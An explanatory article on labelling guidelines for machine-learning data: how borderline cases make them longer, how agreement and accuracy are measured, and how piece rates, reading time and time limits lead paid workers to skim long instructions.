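# How Long Labelling Guidelines Should Be: Borderline Cases, Reading Time and Workers Who Skim

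## What are labelling guidelines, and why do borderline cases make them longer?

Labelling guidelines are the written instructions that tell people how to label data. A label is a short judgement about one item, for example that a photograph contains a dog, that a post is hateful, or that one chatbot answer is better than another. Machine learning uses very large numbers of labels. ImageNet, the picture collection on which deep learning first showed its power in 2012, holds 14 million images, and *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people who labelled them by hand at more than 50,000. Nobody can brief that many people in person, so whoever wants the labels has to write down which items should get which label.

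That person or organisation is the requester, and the people paid to do the labelling are the workers. Social scientists call the guidelines a codebook. One researcher might write them in an afternoon, or a team might develop them together. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of company statements about modern slavery, specialists in machine learning, business, human rights and labelling drafted the guidelines together. A professional labelling company then tried them on a small sample, and the team revised the text whenever it found a pattern in the errors.

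Requesters use some labels to train classifiers, which are programs that sort new items automatically, such as filters for hateful posts. Other labels record which of a chatbot's answers workers prefer, and are used to train the chatbot to give more answers of that kind. The labelling firms Scale AI and Translated managed the workers who made *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of such preferences. Labels can also serve as an answer key for testing a finished model. *HateCheck* (2020), for example, is a set of short posts with known labels for testing hate-speech detectors. If the guidelines draw a line in the wrong place, a model trained on the labels learns the mistake, and a test built from them counts it as correct.

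### Two short questions that grow

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) bases an experiment on the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which hardly seems to need guidelines. It uses this question because anyone can answer it, yet it has many borderline cases.

Suppose the requester writes one line: answer yes if the image shows a dog. This works until a wolf turns up. Whether the wolf counts depends on what the requester wants the labels for, and the picture holds no clue to that. A company training a self-driving car cares about animals the car should avoid, so it probably wants the wolf in. A shop building a product search has no use for wolves but may well want the stuffed toy, which the car company would leave out. The cartoon dog and the statue raise the same problem. (A car should not hit a statue either, but that is a job for a different label.)

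So the car company adds that wolves and foxes count, but drawings, statues and toy dogs do not. These rules create new borderline cases. If wolves and foxes count, workers may wonder whether jackals do, or even cats, if the point is to avoid animals. "Toy dog" is a worse problem because it is also the name for small breeds such as the Chihuahua and the Yorkshire terrier, a sense that Pradhan and colleagues learned only from one of their workers. A worker who knows the term could follow the rule exactly and exclude live dogs. The requester therefore has to add that "toy" means a plaything and that small breeds count. The one-line instruction is now a paragraph, and it still doesn't cover a dog that is half out of the frame.

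Guidelines for the question "Is this post hateful?" grow in the same way, but faster. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, starts by defining hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of race, religion, sex, disability or another listed characteristic. The ban includes slurs. The policy then turns to borderline cases, which are items whose correct label is unclear from the ordinary meaning of the category.

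Suppose a woman posts that a stranger shouted a slur at her sister on the bus. She repeats the slur to complain about it. Meta has a second rule that allows people to repeat slurs to condemn or report them, but their intention must be clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. A worker who sees a slur quoted without comment then has to decide what "clear" means.

The next borderline case is a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Meta allows this too, again if the intention is clear. But Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers forbid slurs in any context, including those that the general policy allows, so the same sentence can need different labels in an ordinary post and in an ad.

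Calling a senator a lying idiot is not hateful conduct, because it attacks no protected characteristic. It becomes hateful conduct if the writer adds that the senator lies like everyone of his religion. An insult that is not hateful conduct may still break Meta's separate rules on bullying, which treat public figures and private individuals differently, according to Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies*.

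Later in the policy, some exceptions have conditions of their own. Meta forbids calls to shut a group out of jobs, but it allows arguments for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender. It allows the same arguments about sexual orientation only if they rest on religious belief. It also allows cursing at a gender during a romantic break-up. Meta presumably added each clause because moderators had seen posts of that kind and could not agree on them.

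### Difficult, ambiguous and subjective items

Workers hesitate over items for different reasons, and longer guidelines help with only some of them.

A difficult item is one that an expert can label easily but other people may get wrong. Most people may mistake a husky photographed in snow for a wolf, but a zoologist would not. An ambiguous item is one that the guidelines leave open. A zoologist may know that the animal is a wolf and still not know whether the requester wants wolves included. Pradhan and colleagues describe ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the guidelines, so the requester can remove it by adding a line to them. A subjective item is one that careful people label differently because their values or experiences differ.

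Writers on the subject do not always distinguish subjective questions from ambiguous ones. Pradhan and colleagues give the cartoon dog as an example of a subjective question, but it is ambiguous by the zoologist test, and workers labelled it far more accurately once the requester's examples covered cartoons.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of labelling projects. They add a category they call impossibility, in which the item lacks the information that the label depends on. The standard example is a reclaimed slur. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that nobody can judge such a post without knowing who wrote it, and datasets usually remove that information.

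Supplying missing information does not seem to be enough to make people agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women social media users to judge posts containing slurs aimed at their own groups, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When participants were asked whether they would report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, agreement was still only 0.18, compared with 0.15 for an author from outside it. Only 21 people completed the task. They received no training, so better instructions might have removed some of the disagreement. But in follow-up interviews, the researchers traced part of it to personal history, which instructions cannot change.

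The answer key of *HateCheck* does not allow for such differences. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists all 81 posts with reclaimed slurs as "non-hateful", along with 173 posts that quote hate to denounce it and 65 insults aimed at individuals. A requester is free to settle cases this way. Whether the guidelines for a subjective task should impose the requester's rule (prescriptive labelling) or ask for the worker's own judgement (descriptive labelling) is a separate question from how to word them.

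Adding text to guidelines resolves ambiguity more directly than it resolves other labelling problems. A paragraph about wolves will not by itself teach anyone to recognise one, and a rule on slurs can settle the label even if people still disagree about the post as much as before.

### Accuracy and agreement

Requesters check labels in two main ways. The first is to measure accuracy on gold items, whose correct labels the requester already knows, often because an expert supplied them. If a worker labels 20 gold items and matches the known label on 18, her accuracy is 90%.

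The figure's reliability depends on which gold items are chosen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested workers' understanding with four items on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly. Such items catch workers who have misunderstood the whole task, but are much less likely to catch those who missed the rule on borderline cases, since items that everyone agrees on are rarely borderline.

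The second check is agreement, which does not require known answers. Two or more workers label the same items, and the requester counts how often their labels match. The raw count overstates how well the workers agree when one label is much more common than the other, so researchers usually correct it for chance. Suppose two workers, A and B, label the same 100 posts as follows.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
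|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: not hateful** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls only one post in ten hateful. Had they handed out labels at random at that rate, they would both have said "hateful" on about 1 post (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) and both "not hateful" on about 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100), and so agreed on 82 without reading anything. The commonest correction for two workers, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining room that they actually gained:

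kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each worker had labelled 50 posts hateful and they had still matched on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The low score in the table reflects real disagreement about hateful posts, since the workers agreed on 5 of the 15 that at least one of them found hateful. Krippendorff's alpha, which Chance and colleagues used, corrects for chance agreement in a similar way and works with any number of workers.

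Labels can be wrong even when kappa is perfect. Suppose the car company, which wants wolves to count, sends out 100 images with the one-line guidelines: 40 show dogs, 20 show wolves and 40 show neither. Two sensible workers say yes to the dogs and no to everything else. Their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 80% overall and zero on the wolves, the only group of images where the company needed its own rule. Adding more workers will not help if they all make the same natural assumption. Pradhan and colleagues collected nine labels per image, and on two of their tasks, one of which counted wolves and foxes as dogs, the majority was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images.

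In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues' interviews suggest that practitioners know this, but most still aim for high agreement because outsiders take it as proof of quality. Harvey and colleagues also cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as worker error and refused to pay, when the more likely cause was ambiguity in the task or too little information in the items.

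### Piece rates and employment

How closely a worker reads the guidelines probably depends a good deal on how the job is organised. In the classic arrangement, the open crowdsourcing platform, a requester posts a batch of small tasks, anyone who qualifies can take some, and workers earn a fixed sum per finished item, known as a piece rate. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon advertised as a "pay-per-task model", set the pattern from 2005 until its closure on September 30, 2026. Many tasks there paid only a few cents, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. Under a piece rate, workers earn nothing for time spent on the guidelines unless the requester adds pay for it. James notes that a flat rate rewards speed and leaves slow, careful workers with a very low hourly wage. Some requesters try to correct for this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*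 recruited workers on Prolific, aimed to pay them $12 an hour, and raised the payment if its time estimate proved too short.

The alternative is a labelling company with managers, training and often employment contracts. Tubaro and colleagues found many arrangements between the two, and note that platforms that began as marketplaces, such as Appen and Clickworker, increasingly hire, train and supervise teams for particular projects. Clients with confidential data tend to avoid open marketplaces. A company can also send questions back to the requester, as the one that labelled *AIMS.au* did, with feedback on weekly samples. The research team paid the company at least $18 per hour of labelling, which had to cover the company's own costs as well as wages.

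Hourly pay removes the direct penalty for reading guidelines, but workers are still rushed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers employed through contractors, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have attracted people with complaints, but that is unlikely to explain such a high figure on its own. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), eleven workers at the outsourcing company Sama with contracts for six to eight hours a day reported working more than eight.

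If labelling guidelines don't cover borderline cases, each worker has to guess how the requester wants them labelled. Adding rules for these cases makes the guidelines longer, and workers who are short of time or paid by the item have reason to skim them, so they may miss some of the rules and not apply them.

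## How long are guidelines in practice, and why do they grow?

Guidelines range in length from one screen to a book. The length depends partly on the task and partly on how the requester employs the workers.

### A page for Atari games

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is an early paper on training AI systems from people's preferences, as developers now do with chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari video game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip in each pair.

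The paper prints the labellers' instructions in full. The Atari instructions are about 660 words long and cover seven games, a warm-up exercise and what to do if the website runs out of clips. The main instruction is to choose the clip "in which better things happen", followed by a line or two about each game. For BeamRider, a shooting game, the entry is ten words long: shooting enemy ships is good and getting shot is very bad.

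The researchers could be this brief because most people already know what playing well means. They also asked the contractors to play the game for five minutes before starting, and anyone who didn't know probably learned more from that than from another page of text.

The instructions get longer where common sense isn't enough to judge the clips. In one version of the racing game Enduro, the researchers wanted the program to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, so that version needed its own entry. For a hopping robot, contractors should judge movement to the right first and consider height only if the two clips are roughly tied. Another rule covers a borderline case, in which the player is already dead when the clip starts. Contractors should treat such a clip as average play, but as bad play if it might include a frame of the death.

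The paper equates 5,000 comparisons with roughly five hours of labour, or less than four seconds each, which leaves no time to look anything up.

### 182 pages for search results

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for people who rate search results, has 182 pages, including a four-page table of contents. This edition dates from September 11, 2025, and Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) lists it as current in October 2026. Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in 2023. They all work for outside companies, and Google expects them to read the manual and take a test on it before they start.

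Raters judge a page's quality from Lowest to Highest and, separately, how well it serves the person who typed the query. Much of the manual deals with particular situations, such as misspelled queries, pages in a foreign language and pages that don't load. The rules for pornographic results depend on whether the query clearly seeks pornography, might seek it or clearly does not. Sections with "examples" in their titles fill roughly a third of the manual, including 14 pages on the lowest-quality web pages.

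Google tells raters to follow the instructions and examples in its 182-page manual and to set aside their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views. In the next sentence, it tells them to always use their best judgment and to represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for, so the manual still leaves some decisions to the rater.

The September 2025 edition of the same manual added examples of how to rate AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Like the contractors in 2017, these raters judge what a model has produced, but "better things happen" would not give them enough guidance. A summary of heart attack symptoms may be pleasant to read but dangerously wrong, and Google cannot assume that 16,000 people will weigh those two qualities the same way.

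### How guidelines grow during a project

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes the standard practice, in which the requester refines the guidelines through one or more rounds of discussion about borderline cases before labelling starts, and workers then apply a fixed text. In large projects, however, the text often keeps changing because new borderline cases turn up among the items.

This happened with SAM 3, a Meta model that outlines everything in a picture that matches a phrase such as "bunk bed". *SAM 3* (2025) describes the labelling in a data card, a standard set of questions and answers about how the developers obtained their labels. Workers at an outside labelling company judged outlines drawn by a model, checked whether any were missing, and corrected or added outlines by hand. Their guidelines split the task into scenarios, gave the expected result for each, and included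 many examples of correct and incorrect outlines.

When workers found a case that the guidelines did not settle, the company asked the researchers, who answered in a shared spreadsheet. The researchers also updated the guidelines frequently to include new cases. After an update, the company retrained its staff and checked that they were following the new text. The researchers met with the company every week to review common mistakes.

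The page count of a set of guidelines can therefore understate how much workers have to know. On this project, workers also had to follow the answers in the spreadsheet. Labelling companies may also keep their own detailed notes, according to *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020).

The SAM 3 researchers deliberately left some questions open, such as whether the outline of "person" should include a backpack the person is wearing, and whether a person in a painting counts. They accepted more than one answer, and for one of their test sets they collected labels from three workers to capture the different readings.

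Two days of training and detailed guidelines did not make the workers agree closely. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, two workers picked at random scored 55.5 against each other, while the best-matching pair among the three scored 76.2. Some of the shortfall comes from imprecise drawing, since the score also drops when the borders of two outlines don't line up. But the researchers took the gap between the two scores as a sign that the task itself is ambiguous.

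People who label data for cars describe the same process. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, held between September 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees mentioned gaps in the coverage of borderline cases in 16 of the interviews. A data scientist at a safety-software supplier said that very concise guidelines cannot also cover every detail: "It is contradictory." A quality expert with 18 years of experience said that trying to define borderline cases more precisely uncovers more exceptions.

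One interviewee gave the example of whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Suppose the requester decides he does, because the car must not hit him. Workers will then ask whether the label also covers a man driving a digger, or one standing in a trench with only his helmet showing. The requester could tell them to mark only the visible parts of a person, but another interviewee warned that workers may interpret even that instruction in different ways.

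After adding a rule, a team also has to decide what to do with finished labels. One interviewee described adding a property to the guidelines and sending completed batches back for correction. Another wanted a record of which version of the rules each batch had followed.

Tseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to guidelines. An update clarifies the existing rules or adds examples, and the old labels stay valid. A modification alters or contradicts a rule, so somebody has to review the old labels and correct or discard them. Because of the cost, they want everyone responsible for the project to approve a modification first.

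The cost of relabelling probably makes guidelines longer than they need to be. When a requester discovers that a rule is badly drawn, replacing it means paying to relabel many items. It is cheaper to keep the rule and add an exception that affects only a few. After a year, the guidelines may contain a dozen exceptions to the same bad rule.

### Google's manual over time

Guidelines can also shrink. The page counts below come from Rijo and from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022).

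| Edition of Google's manual | Pages |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 161 |
| November 2015 | 160 |
| 2020 | 175 |
| 2021 | 172 |
| July 2022 | 167 |
| March 2024 | 170 |
| January 2025 | 181 |
| September 2025 | 182 |

The manual's largest recent increase in length, in January 2025, came from the need to cover new kinds of web page and had little to do with raters disagreeing about familiar ones. Google added definitions of three kinds of spam, including mass-produced content, and defined generative AI for the first time.

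Google has also cut text. In November 2023 it simplified the definitions on one of the two rating scales and removed "outdated and redundant examples" (Google, 2023). From 2013 to 2025 the manual grew by only 21 pages, or 13%. So a requester can add rules for years without the guidelines growing much longer, provided that someone has the time and authority to delete things. Tseng and colleagues recommend that one person own the guidelines, to keep them readable and free of contradictions.

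### What workers found on open platforms

Surveys of open crowdsourcing platforms found that instructions often left out basic information. For *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021), Huynh registered as a new worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded the language and speech tasks on offer at noon each day in the last week of August 2021. She found 102 different tasks and could view 56 of them.

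Fifteen of the 56 tasks (27%) had a problem with their instructions. Twelve had incomplete instructions, which explained or illustrated only some of the labels. Two had instructions that did not help with the actual work, and Huynh and colleagues classed the instructions of only one as ambiguous or vague.

That last figure is probably too low. Anyone can spot a missing definition on a first reading, but readers often don't notice an ambiguous rule until they reach a borderline item. The requester who wrote "toy dog" missed the problem too. The sample is small and leaves out the 46 tasks that Huynh could not open because she lacked the qualifications. Requesters who restrict access to their tasks may also write better instructions.

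Workers themselves reported more trouble. In *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, another open platform. About half said up to 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% said between 31% and 60%, and the remaining 14% said more than 60%. They complained about vague or blank instructions and a lack of examples, but also about "too many words".

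Gadiraju and colleagues then had workers rate the clarity of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks from 2013 and 2014, with five workers rating each task. The average was 3.77 out of 5, higher than the survey would suggest, possibly because these workers judged the tasks' descriptions and instructions without having to do the tasks. Huynh also thought the instructions made sense for the two tasks where they did not help, until she tried to do the work.

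Both studies are several years old, and Mechanical Turk has since closed, so the percentages are weak evidence about the platforms that remain. But the complaints probably still apply, since a requester can easily write guidelines that are too wordy and still lack an example a worker needs.

### Short guidelines for crowds, longer ones for staff

Tseng and colleagues developed their advice from a 2019 workshop with more than 30 experienced managers of labelling projects at Bloomberg. They recommend succinct guidelines for open platforms and allow longer ones for labelling companies and employees when the work requires it. They reason that complicated reference material may put off workers who are paid per item, making it hard to recruit enough of them. Per-item pay presumably also affects the workers who do accept the task.

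Google and Meta fit this pattern. Google's raters work for outside companies, and Meta's SAM 3 workers were full-time and earned an hourly wage. But requesters tend to give their most complicated tasks to employed staff, and those tasks would need long guidelines whoever did them, so the pattern does not show that employed workers absorb long guidelines well.

Some practitioners think complexity causes problems for employed workers too. An expert at a data-labelling company told Saeeda and colleagues that more complexity leads to more inaccuracy "even with perfect data", and the interviewees' recommendations included simpler instructions, pictures and on-screen tips. The interviewees and the managers at Bloomberg were speaking from experience, and neither group had compared labels made under long and short versions of the same guidelines.

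When guidelines have to be long, Tseng and colleagues suggest making them searchable, with page numbers and a linked table of contents, and putting a summary with a few examples next to each item. They also suggest splitting a complicated project into very small tasks where possible. In the driving project, for instance, one group of workers could mark every person in the picture and another could decide which of them are pedestrians. Only the second group would need the rule about construction workers.

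## What does reading the guidelines cost a paid worker?

A worker paid per item earns nothing while she reads the guidelines, so reading them lowers her hourly wage. The wage falls more when the guidelines are longer or when she labels fewer items afterwards.

Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and those reading English as a second language are slower. At 240 words a minute, guidelines of 5,000 words take about 21 minutes to read. The Atari instructions from 2017 would take less than three minutes, and Google's 182-page manual would take nearly four hours if its pages average 300 words.

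### The wage calculation

Suppose a requester pays $0.10 per item and each item takes 30 seconds. A worker who starts labelling at once earns $12 an hour. If she first spends about 21 minutes reading 5,000 words of guidelines and then labels 40 items, she earns $4 for about 41 minutes' work, or about $5.90 an hour. If the job has 2,000 items, the same reading lowers her pay by about 25 cents an hour.

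| Items in the job | Labelling time | Total pay | Hourly wage without reading | Hourly wage with reading (nearest 5 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 minutes | $4 | $12 | $5.90 |
| 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | $40 | $12 | $10.85 |
| 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | $200 | $12 | $11.75 |

The general formula is:

wage with reading = wage without reading × labelling time / (labelling time + reading time)

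The worker's loss depends only on the ratio of reading time to labelling time, so doubling the length of the guidelines increases it as much as halving the number of items. With 5,000 words to read, a worker needs to label about 800 items, or work for about six and a half hours, before the loss drops below 5%.

The requester decides how to divide up the work. If 50 people label 40 items each and all of them read the guidelines, together they spend more than 17 hours reading and less than 17 hours labelling. One person labelling all 2,000 items would read for 21 minutes. Requesters often have good reasons to use many workers, such as speed or a range of opinions on a subjective task, but under a piece rate the extra reading takes up workers' time without adding to their pay.

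Twenty-one minutes is probably an underestimate, because it covers only one reading and a worker also has to remember the rules. Brysbaert reviews earlier work by Carver, who put reading speed at 200 words a minute for learning a text and 138 for memorising it. At those speeds the guidelines would take 25 or 36 minutes, and with 36 minutes of reading the 40-item job pays about $4.25 an hour. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have separate speeds of this kind, but a worker who wants to remember the rules will probably reread some of them.

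A worker may also have to read new versions of the guidelines. An AI fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often go through three or four revisions in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours of workers' time, some of it unpaid.

### Unpaid tests and jobs that never start

Workers often have to read the guidelines before they know how long the job will last. On an open platform, other people may finish the batch first. At professional labelling companies, workers may complete training and then receive no items. Mindrift, which recruits freelancers to train AI systems, advertised more than 5,770 jobs between March and July 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). Many of its workers said they waited weeks or months for a task after onboarding.

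In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 53% of workers said they weren't paid for the tests that qualify them for a job. One worker described passing such a test and then getting no work. Fewer workers (26%) said their training was unpaid, but the share was 56% among independent contractors and 10% among full-time employees. A worker in Ohio said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it.

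In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that workers mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. The article also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who averaged 22.7 hours a week on the platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. Reading guidelines probably takes up only part of those unpaid hours, since workers also spend them looking for tasks.

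Some requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk created a different barrier to entry by accepting only workers who had already completed a large number of tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 approved tasks was a common threshold. Based on a handful of workers' Reddit posts, the estimated median time to reach it was 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. Workers were paid for these tasks, but poorly. The median wage on the platform was $2.54 an hour, compared with $4.14 for tasks that required a record of approved work.

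Kummerfeld considered screening questions as an alternative, but pointed out that anyone who fails them has worked without pay. Workers who fail a test on long guidelines do more unpaid work, because they have to read the guidelines first.

### Time limits for people who rate AI answers

Many people who rate AI answers are paid by the hour rather than by the task. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for some professionals, such as lawyers and programmers. At $150 an hour, 21 minutes of reading costs about $52, which the requester pays if the reading counts as paid time.

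For ordinary raters, a time limit can create the same problem as a piece rate, because extra time may go unpaid. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of workers had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. A worker at Telus, one of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. As this worker understood the system, someone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. Two Telus workers gave their wage as $14 an hour. At that rate, the task would pay $1.17, and a worker who took ten minutes would earn $7 an hour.

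Another worker, formerly at Outlier, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so every week. They presumably skip the long or difficult tasks, where detailed guidelines would help most.

Workers at Google's contractors reportedly faced similar limits in 2023. People rating answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, had complicated instructions and sometimes as little as three minutes per answer, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One task involved comparing an answer with several other sentences and their sources. At 240 words a minute, reading 720 words once takes the full three minutes, leaving no time to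 think or look up a rule.

A more recent account comes from a Guardian article that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. A rater at the contractor GlobalLogic said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started working on Gemini, Bard's successor. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. Reading one takes roughly two minutes, which left about 13 for everything else. Whether that is enough depends on how many factual claims the answer makes. These individual accounts don't show what limits are typical.

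James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. If all the raters stop looking up the rule on borderline cases and go with the same first impression, their labels will match more often. A requester who checks only agreement could conclude that the shorter deadline is working.

### Eight versions of one task

Workers can also respond to long guidelines by turning the task down. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) tested this on Mechanical Turk as part of a broader study of task design. They wrote eight versions of the instructions for one task, in which workers extracted information from a picture and provided a shortened web address. The control version broke seven common pieces of advice about writing instructions, and each of the other versions followed one of them and broke the rest.

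Fifteen workers completed each version (120 in total), earning $0.75 each. Wu and Quinn measured accuracy, time spent, enjoyment and uptake, which is the share of workers who accepted the task after viewing it. Time and enjoyment did not differ significantly between versions. The table gives the results for uptake and accuracy in percentage points. The control had the highest uptake, so all the uptake differences are losses, but the accuracy differences can be in either direction.

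| Advice followed | Loss of uptake compared with control | Difference in accuracy from control |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 20 | 3 |
| Define what each answer means | 26 | 10 |
| Specify the format | 21 | 10 |
| Name the tools to use | 18 | 30 |
| Give examples | 11 | 20 |
| Explain the grounds for accepting or rejecting work | 45 | 3 |
| Make each question answerable independently | 20 | 20 |
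| *Difference needed for significance* | *28* | *32* |

Only the version that explained the grounds for acceptance and rejection had significantly lower uptake than the control. It was also the longest, at 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. Wu and Quinn suggest that its length might have put workers off, and they advise requesters to keep tasks short.

Length is a plausible explanation, because each worker could do the task only once and so could not spread the reading time over many items. But the extra 108 words take only about 27 seconds to read, which is worth about seven cents at the $9.59 an hour these workers averaged. That seems too little to drive away so many people unless they judged the task by how it looked.

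Some workers may have left because of what the extra text said rather than its length. This version listed the mistakes that would cause the requester to reject their work, and workers whose work is rejected lose both the payment and part of their approval rating, which they need to get other tasks. To separate the two explanations, Wu and Quinn would have needed another 199-word version that didn't mention rejection.

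No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy. Wu and Quinn then compared all the versions with each other, and only differences of more than 37 points counted as significant. They report that naming the tools beat independent questions by 50 points and beat explaining acceptance and rejection by 40, and that giving examples beat independent questions by 40. But the table implies that the gap between naming the tools and explaining acceptance and rejection was at most 33 points, which is too small to be significant.

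Scores were probably higher because many workers forgot to shorten the web address, and the versions with tools or examples showed them how. The added text seems to have helped when it addressed a mistake workers were making. But each version had only 15 workers, so one person's result can shift the score by almost seven points, and a real improvement of 20 points could easily go undetected. The experiment also used only one task, with instructions much shorter than most guidelines for borderline cases.

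Losing workers does not always hurt accuracy. Kummerfeld posted two tasks at a planned rate of $12 an hour. In the harder one, workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two people or things. While 216 workers completed it, 657 opened it and gave it back, which earned them nothing. In the easier task, rating how positive or negative sentences were, 224 completed it and only 30 gave it back. On the harder task, the groups that did best also had the most workers give it back, which suggests that workers who expected to do badly were leaving. Pay may also partly explain the returns, since the few workers who posted their earnings had made $8 to $15 an hour on the harder task and $22 to $51 on the easier one.

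### What workers say about clarity, pay and effort

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked US workers on Mechanical Turk what affects which tasks they choose and how much effort they put in. They collected 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Of the remaining workers, 26.3% said that how hard a task is to understand affects whether they start it, and 31.6% said it affects their effort. More workers said the same of the requester's record of approving work (36.2% for starting and 40.1% for effort).

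Huang and colleagues call clarity a key factor, which seems too strong for figures of about 30%. The claim has better support from another question, where workers ranked clear instructions second, after pay, among six signs of a reasonable and reliable requester.

The workers wanted more examples and more detailed instructions. One complained that requesters "only provide super basic, obvious examples", which are little help with borderline cases. For confusing questions about sentiment or subjective ratings, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose of the question. One sentence about purpose can settle several borderline cases. For example, a worker who knows that the labels are for a self-driving car can work out that wolves probably count.

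But workers who ask for more detail may not read it, particularly if reading makes the job pay too little. The median minimum wage respondents would accept for a task was $12 an hour. In the example above, the worker earns $12 an hour if she skips the guidelines, but only about $6 an hour on the short job if she reads them.

A minimum response time does not solve the problem. In the survey, 41.5% of workers said they spend the extra time on other things, and one Reddit user described making lunch before submitting a survey. Maximum times may prevent careful workers from submitting. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work because of its timing unless the time is humanly impossible. Their respondents were the first 207 people to take up the survey, so the sample may overrepresent workers who spend a lot of time on the platform or pick up tasks quickly.

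### When is another rule worth adding?

The requester wants accurate labels, and *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary on AI data work, argues that this gives AI developers an economic reason to invest in clearer instructions and higher pay. A simple model shows why clearer instructions are not always longer ones:

expected gain in accuracy = share of workers who read × sum over all rules of (share of items the rule covers × gain in accuracy on those items)

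Suppose wolves appear in 10% of the car company's images, and reading the rule about them raises a worker's accuracy on those images by 60 percentage points. The rule then raises that worker's accuracy over the whole job by 6 points. If a rule about statues and drawings covers 4% of the images and raises accuracy on them by 50 points, it adds another 2 points, for a total of 8. If 60% of workers read the rules, the company gains 4.8 points in overall accuracy.

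Now the company adds a paragraph about small breeds, which covers 2% of images and is worth 1 point. If the longer text reduces the share of readers to 50%, the gain falls to 4.5 points (0.5 × 9). The new rule is correct and useful, but the company would have got better labels without it. Adding the paragraph improves the labels only if more than about 53% of workers keep reading.

Adding to shorter guidelines can still help overall even if more workers stop reading. If the existing rules had been worth only 2 points, the same addition would bring a net gain as long as more than 40% of workers still read the guidelines. When requesters write the most valuable rules first, each new rule adds less, and a worker who stops reading loses the benefit of more rules.

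These percentages are invented, although researchers have measured how many workers read instructions in practice. The model also assumes that workers read either all of the guidelines or none. If they read from the top and stop when they get bored, adding a rule at the end doesn't affect whether they read the earlier ones, and the main risk is that nobody sees the new rule. The model makes long guidelines look better than they are by assuming that readers remember every rule equally well. Someone who has just read 40 rules will probably forget some of them.

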